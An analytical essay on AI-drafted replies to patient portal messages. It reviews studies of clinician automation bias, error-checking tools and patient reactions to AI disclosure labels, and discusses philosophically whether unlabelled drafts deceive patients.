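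*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether physicians would abandon a wrong AI judgement when the evidence contradicted it. The researchers analysed results from 223 physicians recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

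The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

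Reviewing a message differs from the task in the experiment. Vinas and colleagues deliberately gave the physicians only the labels and the outcomes, whereas a clinician reading the lisinopril draft has a medical education and the patient's record. The physicians also had to learn a pattern over 60 cases, while the clinician has to judge one text. These differences should make the clinician harder to mislead. But the physicians saw the result of every decision within seconds, and a clinician who sends a poor reply may never find out that it was poor.

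The experiments had no group with labels from a human source, so they don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. In earlier work by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that weren't described as coming from AI. Physicians who thought more highly of AI also weren't swayed significantly more. People may be swayed by any ready-made answer they see, which would make anchoring at least as good an explanation as trust in AI.

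*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a contrary result from a randomised trial in real clinics. The chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't. But these physicians could question the patient themselves before deciding anything, whereas a clinician answering a portal message usually has only the patient's few sentences and a reply that is already written.

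### Why a missing question is hard to notice

A clinician who knows better can spot a false statement in a draft because it is there on the screen. To notice an omission, such as the missing question about swelling, the clinician has to think of what a good reply would contain and compare it with the draft. That is much of the work of writing the reply, which the draft was supposed to save.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, makes the same point about omissions. It also reports one of the better results for human review, which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But someone correcting a transcript can compare it with what was said, while a clinician reviewing a drafted reply has no such original unless they work out their own answer first.

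Omissions also seem to be common in related tools. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found a summary inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. These reports cover only the gaps that the physicians noticed.

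Biro's study doesn't settle whether omissions are harder to catch. The physicians missed the misspelled drug name and the outdated vaccine advice about as often as they missed the two emergencies, even though the first two errors were visible in the text of the drafts. The argument that omissions are harder to catch rests more on what the task demands than on direct comparisons in patient messages.

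### Time to change the draft, and the will to stand behind it

Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is an average of 36 seconds each. Some messages need only a glance, which leaves more time for the rest, but the average suggests how much independent thought a hospital can expect. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that rushed care leaves little time for the careful oversight that current rules assume, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Price wants hospitals to give clinicians a limited, clearly defined role in oversight and eventually wants AI systems that can work safely without constant review.

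Clinicians can change any word of a draft, but editing takes time. In the cataract study, surgeons spent an average of 50 seconds on drafts they edited, about as long as they took to write an answer from scratch (52 seconds). Leaving a draft unchanged took less than half as long. One surgeon described the long drafts as a "maze of information" in which it was hard to decide what to add and where. Under these conditions, a clinician may approve a draft because it doesn't seem wrong enough to fix, even if it isn't what they would have said.

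Some of the surgeons described doing this. One would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but left in a draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Several said they often let such differences go, and one worried that, in the longer term, "these answers can manipulate our thinking".

The surgeon could defend the one-week advice if a patient called, because other competent surgeons give it, but it wasn't that surgeon's own advice. Standing behind a message can mean believing that it is what this patient should do, or merely finding it acceptable, and clinicians approving drafts can easily shift from the first standard to the second. The difference hardly matters for hair-washing. Another surgeon in the study pointed out that a hospital would prefer all its doctors to give the same answer, and patients who get conflicting advice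 from two doctors might agree.

Settling for an acceptable draft matters more when the right answer depends on the patient. "Wait for a visit" is acceptable advice for many people with a cough, but a clinician who settles for acceptable may send it to the one whose lips are swelling. In none of these studies were clinicians asked, for each message, whether they would have given the same advice themselves. That would test their commitment to the message better than asking whether they trust the tool. Whether a clinician deserves blame for missing an error is a separate question, since people can fully intend to stand behind a message they have checked badly.

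### Whether review needs to be that good

Supporters of AI drafts can reply that clinicians also make mistakes without AI, and the cataract study supports this. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 from the editing condition and 5 from the instruction condition. The answers written from scratch were often very short, which can be dangerous. They averaged 90 characters, against about 335 for the edited ones, and one poorly rated answer told patients only that they could resume their daily activities after surgery. In a study of record summaries, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

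This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI drafts with a perfect doctor. If lightly reviewed drafts are safer than the messages tired clinicians write themselves, patients are better off with the drafts. But this argument defends the quality of the message, not the claim that it is the clinician's own. The surgeons' answers became safer but contained less of what each surgeon would have said.

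Better drafts should make messages safer still. At the Mayo Clinic, the six clinicians rated the overall quality of Epic's drafts 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for the hospital's own systems. Epic's drafts became less complete as messages got harder, while the other two systems' scores barely changed. Cao and colleagues caution that a draft needing few edits may still take time to verify, and they didn't measure how long the clinicians spent.

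Software can also check a draft before the clinician sees it. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built such a checker at Stanford, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025). They began by listing what can go wrong. Physicians and researchers wrote a first version, a language model applied it to 1,000 real exchanges and proposed additions, and a physician revised the result. The final list has 59 kinds of error in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, privacy and bias.

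The checker is also a language model. It checks the draft against the patient's message and labels any errors it finds using the list. In the improved version, it also receives up to five similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent, matched by physician, department and specialty. For the woman with the cough, those replies might include questions about swelling, which could lead the checker to flag a draft that doesn't ask about it. The method could therefore help catch omissions, as long as earlier clinicians remembered to ask. The archived replies will become a less independent standard as more of them begin as AI drafts.

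A physician reviewed 100 drafts to test the checker. Its F1 score, an average of recall and precision like the Dartmouth study's, was 0.500 out of a possible 1 with the past replies and 0.256 without them. With the past replies, the checker found 58% of the specific errors the physician had labelled, and 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. The physician found something wrong with 57 of the drafts, while the checker flagged 36, so it passed at least 21 that the physician faulted. The researchers picked the sample to include many drafts that software had already flagged, so the 57 isn't an estimate of how often Stanford's drafts are wrong. It also reflects one physician's opinion, and the Mayo ratings suggest another might have marked the drafts differently.

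The Stanford team then ran the improved checker on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians had used and 0.69 among those they hadn't. Clinicians evidently avoided many of the bad drafts, which counts in favour of human review. Missed emergencies and missing safety advice were slightly more common in the used drafts, as one would expect if readers tend to overlook omissions. But the 132 used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, so one or two drafts could account for it. The checker also examined only the drafts, and clinicians may have fixed some of the errors before sending their replies.

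A warning on the screen can help physicians direct their attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six invented cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. However, a real system would sometimes show a green light on a faulty draft, which might make the clinician less watchful than having no light.

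### When errors become rare

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for targets in pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and researchers have found it hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

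The effect doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which rarer targets were no more likely to be missed, possibly because the search was easy. Reading a message also differs from searching an image. But AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a similar problem with AI in diagnosis called *vigilance decrement*, in which clinicians using a system that rarely errs may become less watchful and miss its few errors.

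Biro's team suggested that this had happened to their physicians, since most of the 18 drafts were sound. But four of the 18 were faulty, so errors were not rare. They probably *seemed* rare, because physicians who miss an error count that draft as a good one. A clinician could come to trust a mediocre system this way.

When drafts contain fewer errors, fewer reach patients, even if reviewers get worse at catching them. In 1,000 pictures from Wolfe's experiment, people would miss about 35 of the 500 targets at the higher rate and 3 of the 10 at the lower one. A hospital whose drafts improve tenfold will probably send fewer harmful messages despite less careful review. But the improvement would come from the software, and clinicians would catch a smaller share of the errors.

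*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that health systems should design tools that support clinicians' vigilance, not depend on vigilance alone. One option is to insert known targets among the real cases, which psychologists have tested in visual search. A hospital could occasionally plant an error in a draft, block the message from going out, and tell the clinician at once whether they had caught it. That might keep clinicians alert, and would also show how often they catch errors in their own inboxes, which Biro could only estimate from a simulation.

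## Whether an unlabelled AI draft deceives the patient

A clinician who checks every word of an AI draft can still leave the patient with the false belief that the clinician wrote it. Critics of unlabelled drafts call this deception, and defenders answer that every sentence in the message may be true. Both could be right, because a clinician can deceive a patient without saying anything false.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving by silence

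The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which people lie when they tell someone what they believe to be false and intend that person to believe it. Under this definition, a doctor who sincerely but wrongly tells a patient that lisinopril never causes a cough is mistaken but hasn't lied. Lying also requires a statement, so nobody lies just by staying silent.

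Philosophers dispute parts of this definition, and two of the disputes bear on AI drafts. Seana Shiffrin and Thomas Carson think people can lie by asserting something they don't believe, even if they don't think it's false. Carson and Jennifer Saul think people can lie without intending to deceive. For them, roughly, liars say what they disbelieve in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of their words, and a doctor's message to a patient is surely such a setting.

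A person can mislead someone without saying anything false. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, describes a deliberately misleading statement as a true one that someone uses to lead the audience into a false belief. In a much-discussed example, a woman close to death wants to know how her son is doing. Her doctor met him yesterday, when he was in good health, but has since learned of his death. If the doctor answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine," the statement is true, but she will believe her son is well, just as she would if the doctor lied and said "He's fine."

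Many people feel that the doctor's true answer is the more decent one. Saul's *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) argues that, other things being equal, it is no better. The reason, as Webber (2023) gives it, is that lying and misleading can share an intention and an outcome, and hardly differ in their means. Webber also describes Clea Rees's view that misleading is usually worse, because the misleader exploits the listener's trust both in what people say and in what they imply. Webber takes the more common view that lying is worse. On all of these views, a message can be dishonest even if every sentence in it is true.

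Deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed. Under the traditional definition, deceivers intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that they know or think is false. They can do this without speaking, by wearing a police uniform, or by using a true title, as when an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr." hoping to pass for a physician. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan added deception by omission, in which a person lets someone else acquire or keep a false belief. Parents who don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus deceive in this way.

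Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deception also includes keeping someone from learning a truth, but critics reply that this leaves the person ignorant rather than deceived. A patient who has never wondered who writes her doctor's messages doesn't know that an AI drafts them, but she has no false belief about who does.

### The argument from the clinician's name

Nothing in the lisinopril reply amounts to "I wrote this myself". The charge of deception therefore rests on what the patient gathers from the name at the bottom:

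1. The clinician's name leads the patient to believe that the clinician composed the message.
2. That belief is false.
3. The clinician can foresee that the patient will form it.
4. The belief matters to the patient.
5. So a clinician who sends the message without a label deceives the patient.

A defender of unlabelled drafts can argue that people who sign a text promise only that they endorse it. The head of a bank signs letters that someone else wrote, and customers who find out don't feel cheated. If a clinician's name means "I stand behind this", it is accurate on any message the clinician has properly approved.

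This may well be the right account of what clinicians vouch for when they sign. But a patient can draw a false conclusion from an accurate signature, just as the dying woman can from an accurate report. Patients also have more reason to draw that conclusion from a portal reply than from a bank's letterhead. The woman who asked about her pills wrote to a particular clinician and got an answer in the first person under that clinician's name. And if the name means that the clinician endorses the reply, it is false on a reply that the clinician never read.

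The defence will get stronger as AI drafting becomes familiar. Carson discusses hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their final price. He argues that neither is lying, because neither vouches for the figure. Similarly, once patients generally expect a machine to have written the first version, a clinician's name on a message will no longer imply that the clinician drafted it. Surveys can measure how many patients still assume a human author, and that number will change over time.

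A patient can also be wrong about much more than who drafted a message. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" about refills and an appointment, then asked to say hello to her at the clinic and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. The woman with the cough is in a better position. Her clinician exists, and she can phone the clinic and ask for them, so she is mistaken, at most, about what the clinician did.

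### Choosing the words and deciding what to say

Whether the patient is wrong to believe that the clinician composed the message depends on whether she takes composing to mean choosing the words or working out what to tell her. A defender of unlabelled drafts can argue that only the medical judgement counts, so clinicians who decide on the advice and let a machine phrase it have composed the message in the sense that a patient cares about, much as if they had dictated the gist to a secretary.

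That is a good answer when the model writes the reply from the clinician's notes, but it works less well when the model also supplies the advice. Even if the clinician edits the draft, the judgement may not be their own, as the Boston oncologists' edits to GPT-4's drafts suggest.

So a patient can be wrong about the wording and right about the judgement, or wrong about both.

### Foreseeing a false belief and wanting one

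A clinician who sends an unlabelled draft mostly wants to answer the patient and get to the next message. Any false belief the patient forms about who wrote it is a side effect. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads someone, but adds that a deliberate deceiver must want the other person to reach the false conclusion. The traditional definition of deceiving also requires intent. By these standards, a clinician who merely foresees the patient's mistake doesn't deceive her.

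Under Chisholm and Feehan's broader definition, people can deceive without intending to, and the clinician does deceive the patient. The critic could adopt this definition, but it also covers everyone who passes on an honest mistake, so it is too broad to support the critic's objection.

A more useful question is why the label is missing. Suppose a hospital leaves it out because managers expect patients to think less of labelled messages. The managers then want patients to keep believing that clinicians write the messages. That is an intention to deceive even on a strict definition, as long as the definition covers maintaining a false belief as well as creating one. In this case the hospital is the deceiver, and the clinician whose name appears may have had no say in the software's settings.

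A clinician who decides against typing "AI helped me draft this" for the same reason is in the managers' position, but one who has never thought about the question is not. Saul's argument that misleading and lying do not differ morally doesn't count against the second clinician either, because it is about people who mislead on purpose.

If the clinician foresees that the patient will be mistaken about who wrote the message, the critic can charge the clinician with knowingly letting the patient be wrong, which may be bad enough. But deception in the strict sense also requires that someone wanted the patient to be wrong, and the argument as stated doesn't show that.

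### Why it might matter who composed the message

None of these definitions requires the false belief to be important. The premise that the belief matters to the patient instead explains why anyone should object to the deception. For example, a doctor could deceive a patient about what the doctor had for lunch, but few people would call for a policy against it.

There is some evidence against the defence that patients want correct advice and care no more about who phrased it than about who typed it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) took 65 medical questions from a public Reddit forum, each with one reply by a physician and one by ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 American adults to read one question and one reply and to imagine being the patient. They told each reader at random that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, regardless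 of which actually had.

On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 3.65 for empathy when they believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they believed a chatbot had. Trust in these replies fell from 3.94 to 3.58 when readers believed a chatbot had written them. The physicians' replies scored 2.58 for empathy when attributed to a physician and 2.33 when attributed to a chatbot. The text affected empathy scores about three times as much as the supposed author did, but readers still rated the same replies higher when they believed a physician had written them.

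These readers were imagining somebody else's illness, and the study measured their ratings rather than what patients do. The analysis also excluded anyone who couldn't say who had supposedly written the reply, and patients who skip over a label wouldn't show the same effect.

Defenders of unlabelled AI drafts have a better argument if they compare the drafts to stock phrases. Clinicians have sent stock phrases without labels for years, and hardly anyone calls it deception. Defenders can then argue that either patients don't mind who composed a message, or critics must also condemn every template in the record system.

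The critic can accept that a stock paragraph written to look like a personal letter misleads the patient in the same way as an unlabelled AI draft, and that long use doesn't excuse it. But most stock phrases aren't written to look personal. A patient who reads "Your results are normal, no further action is needed" takes it for a standard notice.

An AI draft that discusses a patient's cough and her pills reads as if someone had thought about her in particular. That may be the main reason patients care who wrote a message. They can't see how much attention their doctor gave them, so they judge it from the message. A clinician who picks a stock phrase has to think about the patient's case at least briefly, but a tailored AI reply can reach her without anyone having thought about her at all.

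### Three kinds of sentence

The argument so far is about the message as a whole, but the sentences in the lisinopril draft raise different problems. "A dry cough is a known side effect of lisinopril" is a medical statement that is true whoever wrote it. If it were false, a label would not make it safe to rely on. "Please do not stop taking it without a visit" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. But the patient will infer that it is safe for her to keep taking the pills, which is a medical claim. She may also infer that a licensed clinician judged it safe for her, and whether that is true depends on what the clinician did.

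An AI draft may say "I have reviewed your chart" before the clinician has done so, but the sentence only needs to be true when the clinician presses send. The clinician can open the chart first or delete the sentence. A clinician who notices the sentence, knows the chart is unopened and sends it anyway, intending the patient to believe it, is lying on the traditional definition. This is so even though the model chose the words, just as it would be if a nurse had written them.

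A draft sent unread is harder to classify. A clinician who doesn't know that a false sentence is there can't believe it false, so on the traditional definition there is no lie. Shiffrin's and Carson's broader view comes closer to counting it as one, since the clinician doesn't believe the sentence true either, but the undecided speakers they discuss at least know what they are asserting. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades a woman that it is. Some philosophers say that he deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The clinician doesn't even know what the message says, like someone who hands over a sealed letter about the bridge. The patient ends up with the same false belief as if the clinician had lied, though recklessness may be a better word for this than lying.

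A line about AI at the end of a message doesn't correct a false claim such as "I reviewed your chart." The patient may still take "I" to mean her clinician. She might instead conclude that the software reviewed her chart, when it may have seen only a small part of it.

Other drafts contain false claims about the clinic. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two primary care physicians examine 201 drafts that Epic's tool had written at Ohio State University's medical center. In 32 of them (16%), at least one physician found mistaken information or assumptions about how the clinic works. Patients can't easily spot such errors, and knowing that AI wrote the draft wouldn't tell them which sentences to doubt.

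### Whether approval can make a feeling one's own

"I'm sorry to hear this" is worded as an expression of feeling, but it may be only good manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". Both know this means she doesn't want company, so the servant isn't trying to make the visitor believe anything false. If patients read "I'm sorry to hear this" as a conventional courtesy, like "Dear Ms Jones", it doesn't deceive them about anyone's feelings.

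Some patients will take an expression of sympathy as more than politeness, and then it matters whether the clinician is sorry. Approving a draft can't create a feeling, but it can let clinicians express one they already have in words they didn't choose, as mourners do when they sing a hymn. A clinician who reads about a patient's cough, feels a little sympathy and leaves the draft's sympathetic sentence in has expressed that sympathy honestly. If the clinician feels nothing, the sentence is politeness or pretence, just as it would be if the clinician had typed it.

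The clinician who hasn't read the patient's message can't use this defence. To be sorry to hear something, one has to have heard it.

Not all warm sentences carry this risk. The phrases that Lee and colleagues counted as good communication include "I appreciate your update" and "It's natural to feel anxious about this". The first claims a feeling on the clinician's behalf, while the second comforts the patient by saying that her anxiety is natural, which is true or false regardless of what the clinician feels. A hospital worried about expressing sympathy that the clinician may not feel could instruct its model to prefer sentences like the second.

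Such wording was common in Lee's sample but far from universal. The physicians credited 87 of the 201 drafts (43%) with good rapport building, meaning expressions of respect or repetition of the patient's key phrases. They judged rapport building inappropriate, inadequate or missing in 35 (17%), and a draft could appear in both counts. Good rapport building was about twice as common in general messages as in clerical ones, such as those about paperwork and test results.

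Responses to emotion were much rarer. The physicians assessed them only where relevant, in at most 26 drafts. They found that 9 drafts named and validated what the patient felt, and 17 did so inadequately or not at all. The model seems to have been better at courtesy than at recognizing distress. Because it was GPT-3.5, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately before they settled their differences, the counts are a rough guide to the early tools and may be of little use for judging current ones.

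Ruben and colleagues compared the wording of replies from ChatGPT and physicians. Trained students rated elements of each reply from 1 (absent) to 3 (very present), without knowing that any of the replies came from a chatbot. For validating the patient's emotions or expressing concern, ChatGPT averaged 1.81 and the physicians 1.19. For reassurance, the scores were 1.75 and 1.46. The gap was largest for seeming rushed, with the physicians at 2.42 and ChatGPT at 1.11.

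Ruben and colleagues print an example pair of replies, one from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Both open with "I'm sorry", so stock sympathy evidently doesn't prove that a machine wrote a message. The physician then tells a frightened 28-year-old "YOU are not a statistic", while ChatGPT calls the anxiety understandable and suggests a mental health professional.

The physicians in this comparison were volunteers answering strangers, and the researchers left out replies that asked for more information. Doctors may write more warmly to patients they know. Still, if busy clinicians seldom write warm sentences and models often do, an unlabelled draft will tend to make a clinician seem warmer and less hurried than they are. A patient could get that impression even if every sentence is sincere.

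### The Koko case

People often cite Koko, a nonprofit mental health service, as proof that patients feel betrayed when they learn that a machine wrote messages they received. Koko's users describe a problem in a few sentences, and other users, who aren't professionals, reply anonymously. In October 2022 Koko let these helpers request a reply from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and then edit, send or reject it.

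Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Morris wrote that about 4,000 people had received support this way and had rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than purely human ones. Morris added, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from vulnerable people and told them afterwards. Edwards reported it that way in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the ethicist Art Caplan, who found it unclear whether users had known and said the test was "highly unethical" if they hadn't.

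In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris says that the messages carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot" and that users had learned about the bot when they joined. Koko also said in *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), a statement signed by Morris, that recipients saw the notice every time a helper used GPT-3. Morris told Gizmodo, for *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" in the tweet were Morris and the Koko team. New Scientist added the correction to its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023).

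The correction didn't end the dispute, because users could have received the notice without understanding it. Morris told Vice that recipients "could decide to read or not" the note. Koko's introduction on the chat platform Discord promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you", which a reader could easily take to mean that people wrote the messages. Critics also objected that no ethics board had reviewed the test, a complaint that would apply even if every user had understood the notice.

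If Morris's account is right, the Koko messages were labelled and recipients liked them, so the case isn't evidence that unlabelled drafts deceive or that recipients react badly when told about the AI. The ratings are hard to check because Morris didn't plan to publish the results, but they are at least plausible. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes a published study in which recipients rated peer supporters' messages 20% more empathetic when a chatbot had helped.

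The case does show how sympathy can lose its value for an experienced reader. Morris had seen many of the messages and came to recognise the ones that helpers had barely edited. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris said this was because machines have no lived experience, so "I understand" sounds inauthentic coming from one. But a human helper had approved each of these messages and may well have understood. Morris evidently felt that approving the words hadn't made them the helper's own.

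Morris also defended Koko by comparing the drafts to a kind of template, the ready-made birthday greetings that social media sites offer. Koko had its own presets, and when Vice's reporters tried the service as helpers, the suggested openings included "I've been there". A helper who chose that opening without having had a similar experience would be telling a small lie, even though no AI was involved.

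Kindness was most of what people wanted from peer support at Koko, so doubts about its source were doubts about the main thing the service offered. A clinic also gives medical advice, and the woman with the cough would probably forgive an "I'm sorry" written by AI if the advice about her pills was sound and her clinician had thought about it.

### Which of the four replies deceive

Sending a reply unread is the clearest case of deception. The patient falsely believes that her clinician considered her question, and she may keep taking the pills because of that belief. The clinician can almost certainly foresee that she will believe this. A clinician who would be embarrassed if she found out is relying on her not knowing, which comes close to wanting her to be wrong. The reply also contains a false claim that the clinician reviewed her chart, and sympathy about a message the clinician hasn't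 read. A label saying that AI drafted the reply would correct only her belief about who wrote the words, and adding "your clinician reviewed this" would be another falsehood.

If the clinician reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it unchanged without opening the chart, the reply contains a false statement that the clinician has read and let stand, so the clinician has lied or at best been careless. If the clinician has opened the chart, every sentence can be true and the sympathy sincere, but the patient is still wrong about who chose the words and partly wrong about who worked out the advice. Whether this is deception depends on the premise about foresight. A clinician who leaves out the label so that the patient will go on thinking the reply is the clinician's own work deceives her, while one who gives it no thought misleads her unintentionally.

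In the half-rewritten reply, the clinician wrote everything the patient is likely to act on, so she isn't deceived about any of it. Her only mistake is to think that the clinician, rather than the AI, wrote the expression of sympathy and one accurate sentence about side effects. The deception argument fails here mainly because that mistake matters so little, although a patient who treasured the sympathy might disagree.

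In the reply drafted from notes, the model wrote nearly all the words, but the patient is right that her clinician decided what to tell her. If that is what she means by composing, her belief is true and the argument fails at the second premise. The exception is again "I'm sorry to hear this", which came from the model. That line is honest if the clinician saw it and meant it, and about as deceptive as most polite remarks if it was left in because deleting it would have seemed rude.

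## How patients react when they are told

Managers may leave out an AI label because they expect patients to think less of labelled messages. Most experiments find a *disclosure penalty*, which is a fall in a reader's rating of a message, or of its sender, when the reader learns that AI was involved. In the experiment closest to a real portal message, though, the penalty was smaller than the rise in ratings from the AI's longer and warmer text.

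### The Duke experiment

Duke University Health System in North Carolina surveys a committee of volunteers, nearly all current or former patients, about its services. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 2,511 committee members for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), and 1,455 responded.

Over three weeks, the researchers sent each participant three invented exchanges between a patient and a "Dr. T". In one, the patient's pharmacy had never received a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. In another, the patient felt sick on a new antibiotic. In the third, the patient had read that a mass on a lung scan was probably a hamartoma, a usually benign growth, and asked whether to worry.

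Each question had two possible replies, one written by physicians and one written by GPT-3.5 that study physicians checked and barely changed. The researchers then attached a human label, an AI label or no label. Under the human label, readers were told that Dr. T had created the whole message "without the use of text generation software". Under the AI label, they were told that such software had helped and that Dr. T had checked the message for accuracy before sending it.

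The researchers randomly assigned 18 combinations of three topics, two true authors and three labelling conditions. Some labels were deliberately false, so a participant might read a reply by GPT-3.5 that was labelled as written entirely by Dr. T. Because every text appeared under every label, the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of their supposed source.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they were satisfied with the interaction, that the information was useful, and that they felt cared for. They preferred the AI's text whatever the label. It scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians' text for satisfaction, with a margin of error of 0.07 points, and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. About 85% of ratings of the AI's replies expressed satisfaction, compared with 76% for the physicians' replies.

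By contrast, the AI label lowered satisfaction, averaged over both kinds of text, by 0.13 points compared with the human label (margin 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 points compared with no label (margin 0.01 to 0.17). The differences look smaller as shares of satisfied ratings, which were 82% with the human label, 81% with no label and 78% with the AI label. The AI label had a larger effect on the sense of being cared for, which fell by 0.19 points compared with the human label and 0.16 points compared with no label.

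The seriousness of the topic made no detectable difference to the label's effect, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected patients to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer. The researchers suggest that patients had not yet worked out where they wanted AI, but add that the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

### What patients assume when there is no label

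The human label raised satisfaction by only 0.04 points over no label, a difference that chance could easily explain. If participants had suspected that software wrote the unlabelled replies, learning that Dr. T had written every word should have raised their scores. Cavalier and colleagues infer that people may assume a human wrote a reply unless told otherwise. That would support the premise that patients who see a clinician's name on a message believe the clinician wrote it.

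The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the researchers never asked participants who they thought had written the replies. Participants who gave no thought to authorship might also have scored unlabelled and human-labelled replies alike, and they would be uninformed rather than mistaken. The human label, which denied the use of text generation software, may also have made some readers think of such software for the first time, which might have cancelled some of the reassurance.

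Patients may also be less sure now than in 2023 that a human writes the messages they receive. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% thought none had and 46% didn't know. The question covered every use of AI in health care, so a patient could be unsure about scans but still assume that a doctor writes the messages. Still, because "don't know" was the most common answer, it would be rash to assume that nearly all patients hold the belief the Duke team inferred.

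If more patients come to suspect that messages are written by AI, they may start to think less of unlabelled messages too. Campos and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people judged their partners less cooperative when they believed the partners were using AI-generated replies. A clinician who never uses AI could likewise lose some of a suspicious patient's goodwill. Labelling a message as human-written would then add more than the 0.04 points it added at Duke.

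### Whether the better text outweighs the label

A clinic deciding whether to adopt labelled AI drafts can use the Duke figures to compare them roughly with the replies its doctors already write. Satisfaction was 0.299 points higher with the AI's text than with a physician's, and 0.091 points lower with the AI label than with no label. If the two effects simply add, a labelled AI draft scores about 0.21 points above an unlabelled human reply. The same calculation works for the other two ratings, using figures that Cavalier and colleagues give in a supplement.

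| Change | Satisfied | Information useful | Felt cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's text to AI text | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| No label to AI label | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Both changes together, if the effects add | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.28 |

If the errors in the two satisfaction estimates are independent, the margin of error around the total of 0.21 runs from about 0.10 to 0.32. A clinic that already uses AI drafts is only deciding whether to add the label, which lowers satisfaction by 0.09 points. For that clinic, the 0.21 matters only as a sign that patients would probably still prefer the labelled messages to the old ones.

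The calculation assumes that the label lowers ratings of AI drafts as much as it lowers ratings of physicians' replies. The researchers tested for such a difference (an *interaction* between true author and label) and found none. But the estimate of the label's effect on AI drafts uses only half the ratings, so they could have missed a moderate difference. If the label lowered ratings of AI drafts by 0.18 points, twice the average, and their advantage without a label was still 0.30, the labelled draft would lead by 0.12 instead of 0.21.

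The advantage of the AI's text is less certain than the effect of the label, because it depends on what the physicians wrote. They answered the patient with the missing prescription with only "Sure, will send it over now." GPT-3.5 took about 70 words to make the same promise, with an apology and thanks for the patient's "diligence". In the antibiotic case, both replies asked about earlier side effects and suggested taking the pills with food, so participants were choosing between a short and a long version of much the same advice. A clinic whose doctors already write full replies would probably gain less from the AI's text, and the label would still lower patients' opinion of the message.

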